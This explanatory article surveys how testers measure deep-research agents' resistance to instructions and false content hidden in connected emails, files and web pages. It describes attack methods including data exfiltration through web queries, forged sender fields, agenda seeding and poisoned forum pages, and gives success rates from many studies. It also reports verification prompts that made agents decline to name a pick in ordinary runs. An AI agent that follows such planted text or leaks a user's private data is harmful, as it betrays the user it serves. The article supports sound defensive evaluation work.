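# Measuring whether deep-research agents resist instructions hidden in connected emails and documents

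## Research agents, connected data and hidden instructions

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans, searches and reads over many rounds and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one. Besides the public web, these agents can now read connected data sources, which are accounts the user has linked to the agent, such as a mailbox, file store or calendar. Google's *Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive* (2025), for example, announced that Gemini Deep Research could draw on a user's email, files and chats alongside web pages.

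Other people write most of the email in a user's mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can send more. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content the agent reads so that it will do something the user did not ask for. Developers and outside researchers measure how well an agent resists by attacking it themselves. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The meaning of this rate depends a good deal on how the agent gets its text.

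### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a deep-research report on today's emails and wants the agent to check every source that might be relevant to the company's process for new employees. It also reports how often an attack on this request worked.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, divides the agent's work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. In ChatGPT, the agent proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the work starts, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The agent then breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which of today's messages mention new staff and which forms those messages refer to, and writes search queries for each.

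Next the agent retrieves material. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* lists the calls it can make: searching the web, opening a page, finding a phrase on the page, searching stored files, querying a connected source and running code. One task may involve tens to hundreds of retrievals and last tens of minutes. Whatever the agent fetches goes straight into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words, and this is how a stranger's text gets in. If someone sent the user a hostile email this morning, the agent will probably open it, because the user asked for today's emails.

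The agent then plans again, and what it has just read shapes the new plan. An email that mentions an onboarding policy prompts a search for that policy. A stranger's text can therefore affect what the agent looks for next as well as what ends up in the report. Luo and colleagues treat this loop as a separate security boundary, and found that only 9 of the 34 studies they examined addressed the planning stage.

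During evidence integration, the agent removes duplicates, resolves conflicts between sources and decides which claims to accept. Luo and colleagues separate this step from retrieval because fetching a bad document and accepting its claims are different failures. Most systems leave judgements of credibility to the model, so the model has to rank a message from the personnel department above one from an unknown sender. Finally, the agent writes the report, where a claim from the hostile email may appear among dozens of properly sourced ones. The user is likely to read all of it as finished research.

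### What a connector grants

A connector, which OpenAI now calls an "app", links the agent to one of the user's accounts. Once the user signs in to a mail account, for example, the agent can reach whatever the mail provider and the user's employer allow that account to share. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the permission settings in ChatGPT control when it asks the user before using its access, but don't change what it can access.

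OpenAI's guide requires a connector to have only two tools when developers attach a private source themselves. One takes a query and returns a list of results, and the other takes an identifier from that list and returns the document. Neither tool sends or deletes anything, and deep research in ChatGPT also uses only the read actions of connected apps.

A read-only agent can still leak private data, because it can usually search the web and a search query is an outgoing message. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can use relevant information from connected apps to inform its web queries. If a query contains a name from a private email, the search sends that name outside the mailbox. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the same risk in runs with several connectors switched on, where text from Outlook could end up in a query to an unrelated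 tool. It adds that runs often last more than ten minutes with no person in the loop.

Research agents can leak private data even when no attacker gives them instructions. Luo and colleagues describe MosaicLeaks, a set of 1,001 research tasks that mix private company documents with the public web. An observer who saw only the agents' queries could infer answers to private questions. Agents that did their tasks better leaked more because they put more context into each query.

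In security engineers' terms, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which OpenAI defines as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the running example, the mailbox is the source and the web query is a sink. The report can also be a sink, since a link or image inside it may carry data out when somebody opens it.

Injection attacks can do harm without leaking any data. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the company's early-2025 account of its safety tests on the product, named two kinds of harm from injection: a wrong answer or recommendation, such as advice to buy the wrong product, and exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a party who should not have it.

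Blocking either the hidden instructions or the leak of private data would, in principle, stop an attack. OpenAI advises developers who handle sensitive data to research the public web first, then read the private data in a second run with no web access. A hostile email would still reach the model in that second run, but the model could not send data out through a web query. Links in the report would remain a problem, and OpenAI tells developers to screen those too.

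### Why a model can take data for orders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from all the text so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that because a model only predicts the next token, it has no built-in notion of data or instructions. SQL injection is an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it.

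Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which prevent a database from interpreting a visitor's input as a command, whatever the input contains. Telephone companies had solved a similar problem earlier. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that phone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

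David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix. He prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf.

Developers try to mark the difference by labeling each part of the context with its role: system text from the developer, messages from the user, the model's own reasoning, and tool output, which includes emails and web pages. The model should use tool output as information and never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these labels. They trained small classifiers on models' internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label.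 When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the results matched the role whose style the text resembled, not the role on its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Training the agent to ignore every instruction it finds in an email would make it close to useless for the report on new employees, since the relevant emails consist largely of instructions, such as to fill in a form or ask someone for approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use cases like this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue more generally that an attacker can always make a false claim which, if it were true, would make the requested action proper. An agent that can't check such claims will sometimes obey an attacker if it accepts them and sometimes fail an honest colleague if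 it rejects them.

Their argument is informal and depends heavily on the agent having no way to check. They accept that a longer history with the user would give the agent more to check against, though an attacker might corrupt that history too. Still, the argument is a decent reason to expect that an agent useful enough to act on what it reads will sometimes act on the wrong thing.

### How this differs from jailbreaks and phishing

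Indirect injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023). They pointed out that once a model retrieves outside text, anyone who can plant text where the model will find it can attack someone else's session, and they listed email as one route. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that hostile prompts were typed by the user.

Direct prompt injection is the older form, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the system or its developer. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce something its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a drug. The two overlap, because a user may impersonate the developer to get a forbidden answer. The user is the attacker in both, but is normally the victim of an indirect injection and may never learn that it happened.

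This matters for testing. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can still fail against an injected email, because the action the email asks for may be perfectly ordinary. Looking up an address in a mailbox and putting it in a query is wrong only because the user did not want it done. A good score on jailbreak tests therefore says little about the emails. (Text can also mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything, which is a separate problem.)

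OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into giving away a password. Both kinds of message rely on a plausible story. Unlike a phishing email, though, an injected one can succeed even if the recipient never opens it, as long as the agent reads it. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* covered a case of this kind, now fixed, which researchers had demonstrated through deep research's Gmail connector.

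### Red-teaming, and why the result is a rate

Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find and measure its weaknesses. For an agent with a mailbox, a tester might fill a test account with ordinary messages, add one that carries an injection, give the agent the user's request and record whether the attack achieved its goal. The tester then repeats the test, because the result may well differ between runs.

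In an example from OpenAI, the same injected email sometimes took control of the agent and sometimes did not, even with the same product and the same request. Outside researchers reported the email to the company in 2025, and in testing with the request about new employees it worked 50% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of runs behind that figure, so it may be rough.

Runs vary partly by design, because a model usually picks each token partly by chance, to a degree that developers set with a parameter called temperature. Runs still differ at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks in a dozen configurations, for 60,000 runs in all. One agent at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst round and 25.2%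 in its best. The paper points to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, the way servers batch requests, and the tools the agent calls, whose timing can vary. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and because an agent builds each step on the last, small differences grew into different strategies.

Overall scores hide how much results on a single task vary between runs. Another of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of the tasks, five identical runs would produce both successes and failures. These were coding agents under no attack, so the percentages don't apply to injected emails, but results there should also vary between runs.

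Research agents also vary in what they choose to read. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but a typical pair of reports shared only one or two. The people, products and organisations they mentioned overlapped more, at about 12%. The result is narrow because it covers one question and one system, and Pykälä and Kaski could not separate differences in what the agent retrieved from differences in how it wrote the material up.

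It does suggest that an agent will often miss an injection on a web page because it visited other pages on that run. A mailbox is much smaller than the web, so an agent told to read all of today's emails will probably open the hostile one on nearly every run. Most of the variation then comes from what the model does after reading it. A tester who had tried OpenAI's example email just once would have had an even chance of recording that the agent resisted it.

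## Injected instructions and content that merely misleads

Suppose the user who asked for a report on new employees receives two hostile emails. One tells the agent to look up an address in the mailbox and put it into a web search, which the user did not ask for. The other falsely announces a change to the company's onboarding policy. If the agent believes it, the agent still writes the report the user asked for but gets it wrong.

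OpenAI's definition of prompt injection requires malicious instructions, so it covers a planted order but not a false announcement. A tester who follows this definition won't learn how the agent handles false announcements, which may well harm the user more.

### Where the line runs

Grammar does not determine whether a text is an injected instruction or merely misleading content. A restaurant review may contain the imperative "order the fish," but an agent that passes on this advice has not obeyed an instruction. An email can also get an agent to act without using an imperative, by describing a company rule that would make the action routine.

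It works better to ask what the model mistakes the text for. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, write the agent's input as an instruction *I* and two kinds of data. Trusted data *T* comes from the tool itself, such as the sender field that a mail service fills in. Untrusted data *U* is whatever outsiders can write, such as the body of an email. The attacker can only add some text *A* to *U*. In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

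LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the tool had supplied *A*:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Misleading content can deceive a model without either confusion. The model correctly reads the false announcement as a claim in the body of an email, but believes it. Choi and colleagues distinguish their category from an attack in which job applicants hide made-up experience in a résumé, because the screening model reads that text as ordinary résumé content.

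### Claims of authority and forged fields

A false claim of authority can be part of an injection or of content that merely misleads, depending on what the attacker uses it for. An email from an outsider posing as the personnel department is an injection if it asks for a list of home addresses, because the false identity supports an instruction. If the email only misstates the holiday allowance, it is false evidence.

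Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse pretexts for a request using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. An attacker can misdescribe the flow, change what the agent believes the norms are, or mix several flows together. They found that defences which separate data from instructions missed such attacks and made agents worse at legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so a test of blunt commands probably covers less and less of what attackers do.

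A forged data field is harder to classify as either an injected instruction or merely misleading content. The agent mistakes part of an email's body for something the mail service supplied, such as a separate message from a colleague. It keeps doing the user's task, as it would with any false evidence, but it is wrong about where the text came from.

Choi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against the same GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, chat and a cloud drive that researchers use for injection tests. Injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases and forged data in 49.1% of 108. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the instruction attacks came with AgentDojo in 2024, giving developers time to train against similar ones, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote the forged data for their own study. Even so, the gap is very large for one agent in one environment.

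Defences designed to stop injected instructions mostly failed against forged data. A filter for injected instructions flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. Another defence, which uses a model to check whether each action fits the user's request, let 94 of the forgeries through because the resulting actions did fit. Only strict data-flow tracking, which labels data by origin and restricts how the agent may use it, stopped every forgery. With this defence, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

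Researchers disagree about whether forged data counts as prompt injection. Choi and colleagues class it as a new kind of indirect prompt injection, while *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the injection of malicious non-prompt data as a separate attack. Two teams could therefore test the same agent and publish very different injection rates. There is a decent case for including forged fields in an injection test, because the tester can use the mail service's records to show that the agent got the sender wrong, without judging whether the message was true.

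### An invented standard of comparison

Luo and colleagues at Peking University, who wrote the survey of deep-research security, also tested attacks that contain no instructions. In what they call agenda seeding, the attacker introduces a made-up criterion for judging products, on which its own product does best. An agent that looks into an unfamiliar criterion is arguably being thorough.

The experiment covered 20 product categories, such as robot vacuums, with five made-up products in each, so no model could know the answer from its training. One product led on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker's product ranked third. A simple research agent searched a closed set of pages in three rounds, wrote a report and named a top pick. The dense version of the set had 18 honest pages per category, and the sparse version had six. Luo and colleagues made 3,520 runs with three models,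 Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, the agent picked the right product every time.

Promotional pages with an added instruction put the attacker's product first in 5% of reports on the dense corpus and 1% on the sparse one, and neither rate differs significantly from the rate with no attack. Agenda seeding, with the same number of pages, put it first in 16% of reports on the dense corpus and 28% on the sparse one, while the right product's share fell from 100% to 80% and 64%, respectively. Each figure comes from 100 runs. The instruction was a single sentence not adapted to the models, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a more capable attacker. The comparison still shows that pages without an instruction can do far more damage than pages with one.

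The three models resisted the instruction about equally well but differed widely on the invented criterion. On the sparse corpus, agenda seeding succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen, 30% with Kimi and 7.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek mentioned the criterion in every report, but the criterion usually didn't decide its ranking. The injection results alone would have given a tester no reason to prefer DeepSeek.

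Luo and colleagues then tried four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek. The figures below combine both corpora, with 160 runs behind each.

| Defence | Attacker's product first, added instruction | Attacker's product first, agenda seeding | Right product first, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detecting and discarding pages with instructions | 0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Dropping searches far from the original question | 1.9% | 20.0% | 100% |
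| Prompting the agent to verify claims | 1.2% | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Marking evidence that traces back to a single site | 3.1% | 15.0% | 100% |

The detector discarded every page that contained an instruction and kept every honest page. It also kept every agenda-seeding page, because those pages contained no instructions. Dropping searches that strayed from the original question made the agent look up the invented criterion less often but didn't change its conclusions, since a criterion for judging robot vacuums is on topic in a report about robot vacuums.

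Verification prompts told the agent to cross-check its sources and to distrust criteria that few of them mention. Judged by attack success rate alone, these prompts were the best of the four defences. They cut the rate by more than half, but largely by making the agent reluctant to choose. With no attack, the agent declined to name a top pick in 12.5% of runs, and accuracy fell from 100% to 86.2%. Under agenda seeding, it declined in 22.5% of runs and chose the right product in 66.2%, down from 73.1% without the prompts.

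Marking evidence that came from only one site did not reduce accuracy, but the benefit was modest, and an attacker could remove most of it by using one more site. Luo and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the attack is feasible. Their corpus was tiny compared with the web, one model wrote all of it, and their agent was much simpler than a commercial product.

### False evidence in larger tests

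Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, expressly exclude instructions and measure how often misleading documents lead agents to adopt a false conclusion. They took 100 research tasks, wrote a false conclusion for each, and produced 5,933 documents supporting them. They then placed documents among the search results of two open-source research systems, each running on three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. The failure rate was 0% without the documents and 54.7% with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

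The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check each one individually. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, all classified as misleading. Yet the models running the agents endorsed the documents' conclusions when they encountered them during a long research task. *DRNOISE* (2026), another benchmark of misleading evidence, similarly found that agents often fail to check the underlying records when a source offers an attractive direct answer.

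The rate rose from 40.5% when the agent met the false documents before starting its research to 85.5% when it met them just before writing the report, probably because an agent that meets them early can still find contradicting evidence in later searches. Documents attributed to high-authority institutions succeeded in 61.0% of runs, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. The difference was larger in Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local sources alongside its normal web search, at 54% compared with 8%. False authority can therefore help a document mislead an agent even when the document contains no instructions.

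Zhu and colleagues also tested two defences on one of the open-source systems. They asked it to verify its evidence, and they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Without these defences, 60% to 76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both, 15% to 62% did. One model did worse with both defences than with either alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same contaminated sources.

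Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested an attack called WARP, which makes a smaller change to the evidence. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research systems. For each topic, they added a short promotion of something fictitious to one user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, that the system already tended to retrieve. They altered the page only on its way to the agent, not on the live web. The fictitious name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the system. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51%, but that range counts only runs in which the search returned the altered page.

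Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial products because that would have meant publishing false content on the real web. They instead counted how often the products cited user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. The two products may therefore differ a lot in how exposed they are, although agents may also read pages they don't cite. Filters for unnatural wording did not help, because the added text was on average more fluent than genuine posts. Blocking user-written sites lowered the quality of reports by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the scale is not very sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience from ordinary users.

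Pan, Zhang and colleagues (*FORGE*, 2026) measured how much of a report can end up repeating false documents. They gave an open-source agent 25 questions and, for each one, added up to five coordinated false documents to the real search results. A separate model extracted 30 claims from each report and marked those that matched the false documents. The score is the matching claims' share of the total weight of all 30, where a checkable fact weighs 4 and a claim that frames the whole topic weighs 8. The researchers chose these weights themselves. With five false documents, the average score was 26.4%. The score is a share of a report's content, so it can't be compared with the share of reports in which an attack succeeds.

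Most of the damage came through the agent's research plan. When Pan and colleagues reused a plan from a run with one false document, raising the number of false documents in the search results from one to five left the score at 14.1%. A plan from a run with five false documents gave a score of 22.8% even when the search results contained only one. Their defence was to repeat the user's original question whenever the agent planned its next steps. On a subset of ten questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the reports. Luo and colleagues based their search-dropping defence on this idea, but it drops searches based on their similarity to the question. Its failure against agenda seeding therefore does not show that Pan and colleagues' defence would fail too.

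The results for plain false claims seem to conflict. In the Peking University sandbox, when pages simply called the attacker's product the best, it came first in 0% of reports on the dense corpus and 6% on the sparse one, while a single document misled Zhu and colleagues' agents more than half the time. The most likely explanation is that the amount of contrary evidence differed. The sandbox was full of honest reviews that favoured another product. Some of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, and few web pages refute such claims.

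If that is right, false claims could be more likely to mislead an agent when they appear in a mailbox. The onboarding policy may appear in only two or three messages, so there would be little to contradict a forged one. But the agent can check who sent a message, while it often can't check who wrote a web page. None of these four studies tested a mailbox, so we can only guess which effect is stronger.

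### Whether it belongs in an injection test

The main reason to include misleading content is that the user gets the same bad recommendation whether an injected instruction or a false page caused it. OpenAI's early system card for deep research listed wrong answers among the harms of injection. Luo and colleagues add that a research agent's job is to draw conclusions from data, so an attacker doesn't need instructions to change a conclusion. A test restricted to instructions also encourages developers to build better instruction detectors, but in the sandbox even a perfect detector had no effect on agenda seeding.

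Failure is harder to define for false evidence than for injected instructions. To tell whether an agent wrongly followed an injected instruction, the tester needs to know only what the user asked for and what the agent did, but judging its response to false evidence also requires knowing the truth and what a careful reader could have found out. Luo and colleagues could score their runs because they had invented the products. In a real mailbox, a competent human assistant might also repeat a forged announcement if nothing contradicted it, so counting this as a failure by the agent would mostly measure how well the attacker lies.

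Injected instructions and misleading content also need different remedies. A developer can limit the harm from injected instructions by restricting what the agent may do, such as by removing its web access while it reads private mail. This doesn't help a reader who believes a false report. Better judgement of sources might help that reader, but none of the four studies of misleading evidence measured whether private data leaked, so a good result on one of them isn't evidence that an agent is safe against exfiltration.

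Combining both kinds of attack in one rate would also hide how much their success rates differ, and the result would depend mostly on how many of each kind the tester wrote. In Choi and colleagues' test, about 2 of the 935 instruction attacks and 53 of the 108 forgeries succeeded, or 5.3% overall. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would have been about 25%.

It seems best to test both injected instructions and misleading content, and to publish the results separately. For the report on new employees, a tester could plant the order and the false announcement in different runs and give a success rate for each. The rate for false announcements should come with the share of genuine announcements that the agent still reports correctly, since an agent that trusts no email would otherwise get a perfect score.

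## What the tester lets the attacker control

Before planting a hostile email in a test mailbox, the tester must decide who is supposed to have sent it. A stranger who knows only the user's address can do much less than a colleague who can edit the company's onboarding file. The threat model is the tester's statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and a success rate means little without it.

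*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much attack success depends on this choice. Its benchmark, StakeBench, tests shopping agents that operate a web browser in a simulated online shop. The team ran two agents, each with two models, for 3,168 attacked runs in total. When the attacker could write only reviews and similar content on the shop's pages, attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. When the attacker could write into the user's own request, they succeeded in 77% to 92%. Both groups of runs used the same agents, though the attacks were not identical. Wang and colleagues treat only the lower range as a guide to real risk, because no reviewer or seller can rewrite what a user asks for.

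### A scale drawn for the open web

In their survey of deep-research security, Luo and colleagues sort attackers into levels by what they can do. Some of the 34 studies they examined cover more than one level.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: there is no attacker, and the agent fails unaided, for example by inventing a reference | 1 |
| C1 | Publish web pages | 23 |
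| C2 | Edit existing pages on other people's sites, such as forum threads | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into the agent's search results | 2 |
| C4 | Give the agent requests, as a malicious user | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control part of the supply chain, such as a search service or tool server | 0 |

The agenda-seeding attack is at level C1, and WARP, which alters a single user-written page, is at C2. Luo and colleagues order the levels from weakest to strongest, but the ranking doesn't hold up very well, because an observer at C5 cannot change anything the agent reads, while a publisher at C1 can. The survey concludes from WARP that the kind of access matters more than its strength, since editing one page that agents already retrieve works better than publishing many new ones.

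Readers also can't tell from a level what the tester did. The survey puts Zhu and colleagues' study of misleading documents at C1, presumably because anyone can publish such a document. But the researchers placed the documents directly among an agent's search results, which a real C1 attacker can't do, so their failure rates don't reflect how hard it is to get a document to appear there.

### Email and shared files

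The scale is poorly suited to a mailbox. Luo and colleagues surveyed systems that search the web on their own and excluded studies that dealt only with closed document collections. Their threat model covers private documents mainly as something an attacker might steal, and hardly at all as a means of attacking the system.

An attacker who emails the user is closest to a C1 attacker, since they write new content and control nothing else. But a new web page has to compete for a place in the search results, while an email that gets past the spam filter is already in the inbox. An agent told to read all of today's messages will open it, which gives the sender something like the power of a C3 attacker without having compromised any search service. If the agent instead searches the mailbox for messages about onboarding, the attacker's email has to match the query, and the sender's power is again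 something like that of a C1 attacker.

Files complicate this further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, lists attachments, calendar invites and shared documents among the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions. A stranger who shares a new file resembles a C1 attacker, and someone who edits the whole team's onboarding document resembles a C2 attacker. On the web, a C2 attacker needs only a forum account, but editing a team document usually requires being a colleague or using a stolen account. Two tests at level C2 could therefore cover attacks that very different numbers of people could carry out.

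Studies of email agents tend to list the attacker's powers one by one instead. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the victim's address and controls only the emails sent to it. The attacker has no access to the victim's device, password, mail server or request to the agent. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated email assistant, defines control over the message more exactly. The attacker chooses the sender, subject and body fields and may display someone else's name, but cannot send mail as the user or alter genuine messages in transit. When a message falsely claims authority, an agent that sees only display names has less to check than one that sees full addresses, so a tester should record which the agent received.

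*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) lets the attacker write in an email, a file, an attachment or a database cell. Few strangers can write to a company's database, so a single rate across all four would mix attacks anyone could attempt with those that need inside access. In tests described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan was stricter and put injections only in places that arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach. That seems a good default for a mailbox, with attacks by colleagues tested and reported separately.

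### What the attacker knows

Two attackers who can send the same email may differ in what they know about the user's request, the model, the defences and the results of earlier attempts. Luo and colleagues want testers to report the attacker's knowledge together with the level, because success rates from different studies are not comparable otherwise.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has read the public literature on defences but doesn't know which defence is installed or what the user will request. The attacker therefore needs one text that works for several requests. The only feedback is a count of successes. Ma and colleagues justify this with the example of a diverted payment, where the attacker can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. The same reasoning applies to private data stolen from a mailbox. It would not apply to a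 false sentence in a research report, because the attacker normally never sees the report.

The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) knows much more, including the task, which agent it is attacking and how that agent responded to earlier attempts. Only the model's internals, private instructions and safety logic stay hidden. OpenAI goes further with the model it trained to find injections against its own browser agent. This in-house attacker receives the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

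Testers have a principled reason to be this generous. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) follows a convention, dating back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. The result then reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. This assumption is right for deciding whether a defence works at all, but less suitable for estimating how often strangers' emails will succeed. Anyone can subscribe to the product, but a stranger rarely knows what the user asked for that morning. The most realistic attacker for a mailbox test is therefore probably one who knows the product but not the request.

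Some evidence suggests that even small pieces of knowledge affect how often an attack succeeds. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), injections that referred to the user and the model only in general terms succeeded 12.7% of the time. Including both correct names raised that rate by 4.1 percentage points, and getting either name wrong lowered it by 1.6. Knowing the defence or seeing the results of earlier attempts can matter much more, because the attacker can then adapt.

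An attacker can also have knowledge of particular models that nobody intended to give it. Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns readers to be cautious about comparing models. A model may look more resistant because the attacker trained against a different one.

### How much the user's request leaves open

The tester writes the user's request as well as the attack. A narrow request might be to find a new employee's start date in the personnel department's latest message. OpenAI's example uses a much broader request, to check every relevant source. This leads the agent to read more messages, including the one containing the attack, and makes more actions look like part of the job.

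OpenAI gave no success rate for a narrower request, so nobody can tell how much the request's breadth contributed to the 50% it reported. It does advise users of its browser agent to avoid broad requests, saying that wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. It adds that specific requests make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

Ma and colleagues tested this by sorting requests into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details. In the second, the user states the action but leaves the agent to find some details in a document, as when asking it to pay a bill. In the third, the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the content calls for. Attacks succeeded far more often in the third group. Ma and colleagues point out that people typically leave at least some details open, because the point of delegating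 a task is to avoid spelling everything out.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the vaguest requests left a value entirely to untrusted content, and the most specific gave both the value and the procedure. Between the vaguest and most specific requests, attack success fell from 50.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 42.9% to 36.0% for another. Wang and colleagues varied the user's request for one type of attack on their shopping agents. The attack succeeded in 78% of runs with the full request, 66% when the user no longer authorised the agent to complete purchases, and 61% when the request no longer mentioned time pressure.

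A narrow request can also make an attack more likely to succeed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that naming a location on the site generally lowered attack success, but success rose from 52% to 59% when the request pointed to the "About" section of a profile, where agents were already vulnerable. Being specific probably helps only if it steers the agent away from the hostile text. For example, if a user asks for the newest message about onboarding, that message may be from the attacker.

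The user's request can even determine whether a case counts as an injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) includes a case only if the request settles the decision under attack or names the record or procedure that settles it. Suppose a buyer requests a refund and falsely claims that the goods arrived damaged. If the user asked only what reason the buyer gave, an agent that repeats the claim has answered correctly.

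This rule makes scoring much cleaner, but it would probably exclude a request to check every source, because such a request doesn't specify which record decides the answer. *Beyond Instruction Override* acknowledges that excluded cases may still be prompt injections. They may also be typical of deep research, since people use these agents when they don't know which source has the answer. A tester could cover both kinds of request by placing the same hostile email in the same mailbox and running the agent once with a narrow request and once with a broad one.

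### Whether the agent reaches the hostile text

An attack can fail because the agent never reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separated such failures from real resistance. It tested a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling a tool, and takes in each result before its next step. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Rashidi gave it 20 office tasks, each designed around a sequence of three tools, and placed an injection at one of five positions in the sequence. Each task ran once at each position, giving 20 runs per position.

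| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate at position *d* is the product of two probabilities:

ASR(*d*) = P(reach the text at *d*) × P(follow it, once reached)

For the first tool this is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, and for the second it is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. Most of the drop comes from the first factor. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contact list, where the injection was. No task needed a fourth or fifth tool, so the zeros for those tools are very weak evidence of resistance.

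The second factor also fell, from 12 of 18 runs to 2 of 7. Rashidi suggests that reading harmless results first may keep the agent on its task, but also that tasks that reach a third tool may differ in other ways. Seven runs are too few to tell which explanation is right. Rashidi also inferred whether an agent had reached the injection from its number of tool calls, which may be unreliable because at least one agent called the tools out of order.

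The attack success rate against a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 0% at every position. With the injection in the first tool's result, the model ignored it in 11 of the 20 runs. In the other 9, the model called no tools and so never received the injection, but the 0% rate doesn't distinguish these runs from the ones in which it resisted.

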